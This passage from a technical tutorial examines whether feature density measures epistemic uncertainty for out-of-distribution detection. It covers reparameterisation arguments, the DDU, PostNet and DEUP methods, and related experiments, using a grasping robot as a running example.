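Density also depends on the numbers used to describe an object. If an invertible function $g$ replaces a feature $z$ with $g(z)$, the density at the corresponding point becomes

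$$p_{\text{new}}(g(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{|g'(z)|}.$$

With several features, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces $g'$. Stretching a region spreads out its examples and lowers their density.

Suppose $z$ has a standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.399 at $z=0$ and 0.054 at $z=2$. The function $g(z)=z+4.5\tanh(2z)$ always increases, so it loses no information. Applying $g$ divides the density at each point by the slope of $g$, which is 10 at $z=0$ and about 1.01 at $z=2$, so the densities become 0.040 and 0.053. The point at the centre of the data now has the lower density, but a network that inverts $g$ can make exactly the same predictions as before.

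Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that such a change can produce almost any ranking. Let $p$ be a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and let $s$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Their construction keeps every coordinate except the last, which it replaces with

$$\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt .$$

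The slope of the new coordinate is $p/s$, so the new density is $p/(p/s)=s$. If $s$ is higher for outliers than for ordinary points, ranking by a perfectly estimated density treats the outliers as less uncertain than the ordinary points.

The problem remains even when the overall distribution is fixed. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, an invertible transformation can swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier while preserving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The transformation first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small region so that the two points trade places, and then undoes the first step.

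They also give an example that requires no deliberate change of features. In a picture of random pixels, a few white pixels stand out among many black ones. The black pixels are 1,000 times as common, but their shades also fill 1,000 times the volume, so both groups have the same density. A dark grey that looks almost black has about a tenth of that density. A perfect density model therefore flags the dark grey pixels and accepts the white ones.

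The features of a trained network can't vary as freely as the theorem allows. Linear changes, such as rotations and rescaling, multiply every density by the same factor, so they preserve the ranking of inputs by density. Nonlinear changes to the features that the output layer uses would usually change the predictions, because that layer is linear. But with ten classes, the probabilities depend on at most nine directions in feature space. In a network with 512 features, nonlinear changes confined to the other 503 directions would leave every prediction the same. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that directions of little use for classification detect images of house numbers well, so density relies partly on geometry that the class labels do not determine.

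Two robots could therefore grip every object identically, and make the same error on a given mug, but ask for help with different objects because their features differ. The variance of a linear output would also differ, since changing the features changes which relationships the output can represent.

### The training-set-size experiment

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the link between density and knowledge by training spectrally normalized ResNet-18 networks on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the average log-density of the test images with the mutual information of an ensemble of five networks trained on the same data.

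| Training set | Log-density | Mutual information | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 | 0.74 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 | 0.66 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | −1,279 | 0.029 | 0.83 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | −1,715 | 0.457 | 0.32 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | −1,290 | 0.225 | 0.23 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | −325 | 0.048 | 0.27 |

With more training data, density rose and the networks in the ensemble disagreed less, as would be expected if low density measures lack of knowledge. Softmax entropy showed no steady trend. The correlation between negative log-density and the ensemble's mutual information was 0.81 for Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 for CIFAR-10.

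Each correlation is computed from only three pairs of averages. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation of at least 0.81 about 20% of the time, and of at least 0.96 about 10% of the time. Any two quantities that fall steadily as the training set grows will also correlate positively. The averages do not show whether the ensemble disagrees most on the images with the lowest density, as it must if density is to work as a score for individual inputs.

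The rise in density also needs an explanation, because a perfectly fitted density over fixed features would not change with the number of examples. Better covariance estimates probably explain part of it. If the features were exactly Gaussian with 512 entries, smaller estimation errors would raise the log-density by about 170 between 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10, compared with the observed rise of 965.

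Most of the remaining rise must come from the features, since each training set produced a different network. Some of that rise may reflect knowledge, because a network trained on more images may place test images closer to training images of the same class. But the density also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling all 512 features lowers the log-density by 355 without changing what the network has learned.

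The two extreme values for Dirty-MNIST probably have a numerical cause. One per cent of the data is about 120 images per class, too few for a 512-dimensional covariance matrix to be invertible. If the computed variance along some direction were $2\times10^{-15}$, which is close to rounding error, a deviation of 1 in that direction would give a log-density of about $-2.5\times10^{14}$. With 10% of the data, each class has about 1,200 images, and the log-density returns to an ordinary size. But this explanation is incomplete, because 10% of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images per class, which is also too few, and its log-density was still −1,715.

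### Unfamiliar but irrelevant

An input can also have low density when the network has nothing more to learn about it. In the toy example by van Amersfoort and colleagues, the input (1, 1000) is extreme only in the second of two variables, which is unrelated to the label. A classifier that ignores that variable is as accurate on this input as on any other.

The variance formula shows how much knowing that a variable is irrelevant can reduce uncertainty. Suppose a linear output predicts a number from the same two variables after 10,000 examples. The standard deviation of the second weight is about $0.01s$. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a standard deviation of about $10s$ in the prediction, or a variance of about $100s^2$. If the engineer knows that the second variable doesn't matter and removes it, the variance drops to $0.0002s^2$. The high uncertainty was reasonable before this removal because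 the data had not ruled out a small effect.

van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building such knowledge into the network, as convolutional layers do when they treat an object in the same way wherever it appears in an image. This requires knowing in advance which changes are irrelevant.

Someone might paint the shelves blue. Every image would then have a low density, and the robot would ask for help with objects it can already grip well. If the blue shelves instead marked an area for frozen goods, which are slippery, the same requests would be justified. Density would be equally low in both cases because it measures how unusual the images are, not how colour relates to the right grip.

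### What the features leave out

The opposite failure occurs when an unfamiliar input gets a high density. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

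A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. The features of dogs, used as OOD inputs, overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. No other density fitted to those features could do much better if the overlap is as complete as it looks.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and OOD features to estimate how much information the features of larger networks contain. They tested four ImageNet networks, and even this "oracle" made many mistakes on difficult OOD sets. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error, but that name is too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find. For example, a linear classifier could not separate OOD features that surrounded the familiar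 ones on all sides, although a Mahalanobis distance could.

The networks often contained useful information that the distance didn't capture. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the familiar and OOD features combined, then computed the distance using only the number of directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped most with one OOD set made detection worse on others, as also happens with tuned layer weights.

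These errors fell slowly as models got larger. On the hardest set, overlapping features caused an estimated error of more than 5% even for the largest vision transformer tested, which had trained on a huge collection of internet images.

These networks had no spectral normalization, so the experiments do not test that remedy. However, the ResNets did have the residual connections that Mukhoti and colleagues consider more important, and normalization added little in most of DDU's own tests. Li and colleagues' results rule out a general guarantee that feature-based scores are reliable for every possible input, but the scores can still be useful in practice. Li and colleagues accept that they sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

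If the robot has learned only to tell boxes, bottles and tins apart, it may give a glass bottle the same features as a plastic one. The glass bottle then has high feature density, so DDU's two-score rule classifies it as familiar. The robot doesn't ask for help and may break the glass.

### Better densities and worse detectors

Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to familiar data became worse at every step, but OOD detection improved. If low density measured unfamiliarity, a better density estimate should have given better detection.

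A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. The true density of the familiar data is highest at 0, so a familiar input at −1 has a lower density than an OOD input at 0.5. Using this density to detect OOD inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A density model wrongly centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger values, and its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible value.

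The best score depends on both distributions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})},$$

and the denominator alone says nothing about the numerator. This ratio also answers the objection about changing the features, because any stretching divides both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for that reason, but they note that the user must guess how anomalies are distributed. Relative Mahalanobis distance resembles a ratio of this kind, with a Gaussian fitted to all the training data in the numerator. After a nonlinear change, however, the refitted Gaussians would generally give a different ratio.

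Using real examples of anomalies requires a similar guess. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. An engineer could add photographs of glass bottles to the robot's training data as objects to refuse, but this might not help it refuse a sleeping cat.

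### Unlimited familiar data

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty itself is the wrong measure for OOD detection. With unlimited in-distribution training data, there would be no uncertainty left about the model's weights, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. They illustrate this with a Bayesian output layer trained on fixed ResNet-18 features to separate three classes. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting OOD inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary output layer.

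This result may depend on the score used in the experiment. In the linear formula, the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for every input, so the inputs keep the same ranking and the variance's AUROC does not fall. The experiment's score was the highest class probability after averaging over the uncertain weights. As the variance shrinks, it affects that average less, and the score becomes an ordinary softmax probability. A system that used the variance separately could avoid this drop in AUROC.

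After a million grips, the formula could give a very small variance for a strange object, because it relies on the same linear relationship holding everywhere. Feature density would stay low for that object however many familiar grips the robot had practised. This insensitivity to the number of examples is useful here, because the robot still asks for help when the relationship it has learned may no longer apply.

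### Confident errors among familiar inputs

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose a definition of epistemic uncertainty that doesn't mention density. The excess risk of a predictor $f$ on an input $x$ is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor $f^*$ could achieve there:

$$\operatorname{ER}(f,x)=\mathbb E\big[\,l(Y,f(x))\,\big]-\mathbb E\big[\,l(Y,f^*(x))\,\big].$$

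The second term is the aleatoric uncertainty. If people label a scrawl "3" half the time and "8" the other half, the lowest possible expected loss is 1 bit. A network that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "8" has an expected loss of 1.74 bits, so its excess risk is 0.74 bits.

Part of the excess risk comes from having too little data, and part from a model that cannot represent the right answer, so a model can make confident errors even where the data are dense. Suppose the right output is $x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, the best straight line predicts 1/3 everywhere. At $x=0$ its squared error is 1/9, although the data there are as dense as anywhere else and the variance of the line's output has fallen to zero.

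Lahlou and colleagues show a similar failure in a Gaussian process. They trained it on points at both ends of an interval, and in the gap between them, the true function was far outside the predicted range. After they added five points, the estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere, even though the earlier estimates had been too low.

They argue that neural networks have this problem too, because the training procedure limits which functions a network can learn. Unlike the straight line, a network may correct such an error if it gets more examples from the region where its predictions are wrong. But someone who chooses new examples where density is low wouldn't look there. If the robot always grips wet tins too loosely, and its training data already contain many wet tins, density gives no reason to ask for help or collect more grips.

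### Multiplying density by a count

*Posterior Network* (2020) addresses the objection about the number of examples. The method, which Postels and colleagues tested under the name PostNet, multiplies the density for each class by the number of training examples in that class:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,p(z\mid c).$$

The product is a pseudo-count, an amount of evidence comparable to a number of examples. As in DAEDL, each class's probability is its parameter's share of the total. Suppose each of ten classes has 5,000 examples, and an input has a density of 0.001 for one class and almost zero for the others. The pseudo-count for that class is 5, so its probability is 6/15, or 0.40. With twice as many examples, the pseudo-count is 10 and the probability rises to 11/20, or 0.55. An input far from all the data gets a probability of 0.10 for every class.

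This would distinguish the robot with 500 grips from the one with 50,000. If all classes were equally common, it wouldn't help either robot rank two objects, because it would multiply every density by the same number. On the corrupted photographs used by Postels and colleagues, which had balanced classes, the method ranked errors about as well as softmax entropy.

Pseudo-counts are also sensitive to the choice of features. *Posterior Network* compares feature spaces with 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions. With six features, doubling their scale divides the density by 64, so a pseudo-count of 5 becomes about 0.08. Because the network and the densities train together, training can adjust the scale to lower the loss. But the pseudo-count is still not a literal count of relevant examples, and it doesn't reveal confident errors in dense regions.

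### Learning the excess error

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), the method of Lahlou and colleagues, uses density as a clue to the excess risk instead of treating it as the answer. After training the main network, the engineer measures its loss on held-out labelled examples and trains a second model, the error predictor, to predict those losses. Subtracting an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then gives the epistemic uncertainty:

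$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

The errors used to train the error predictor must come from examples outside the network's training set. A network's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data, so a predictor trained on them would underestimate the uncertainty elsewhere.

Estimating $a(x)$ requires separate information. If the outcomes contain no noise, $a(x)$ is zero. If the engineer can repeat a measurement, the variance between repetitions estimates $a(x)$. For example, three measurements of 4, 5 and 9 for the same object give a variance of 7. When neither condition holds, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which again mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

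In active learning, the training set keeps changing, so the same input can have a large error in one round and a small one in the next. DEUP therefore gives the error predictor information about the current training set, such as the log-density at the input, the variance of a model's predictions there and whether the input is already in the training set. Lahlou and colleagues found that the input alone was not enough to predict errors reliably in this setting. If the system measures the loss on each newly chosen example before training on it, that loss is an error on unseen data.

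The engineer could record how often held-out objects slip when the robot grips them. Suppose the slip rate is 2% at high density, 6% at medium density and 15% at low density, and that a rate of 2% is unavoidable. The excess error is then 0, 4 and 13 percentage points. If the error predictor also receives the image features, it can learn to predict no extra slips for blue shelves and many for wet tins, even though the tins have a high density. The engineer could also refit the predictor if the main network's features changed.

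These corrections depend on held-out examples of the relevant cases. If the robot has never gripped a glass bottle and gives it the same features as a plastic one, the error predictor will give both bottles the same low estimate. For an object with a lower feature density than anything in the held-out set, the predictor has to extrapolate from the errors on more familiar objects.
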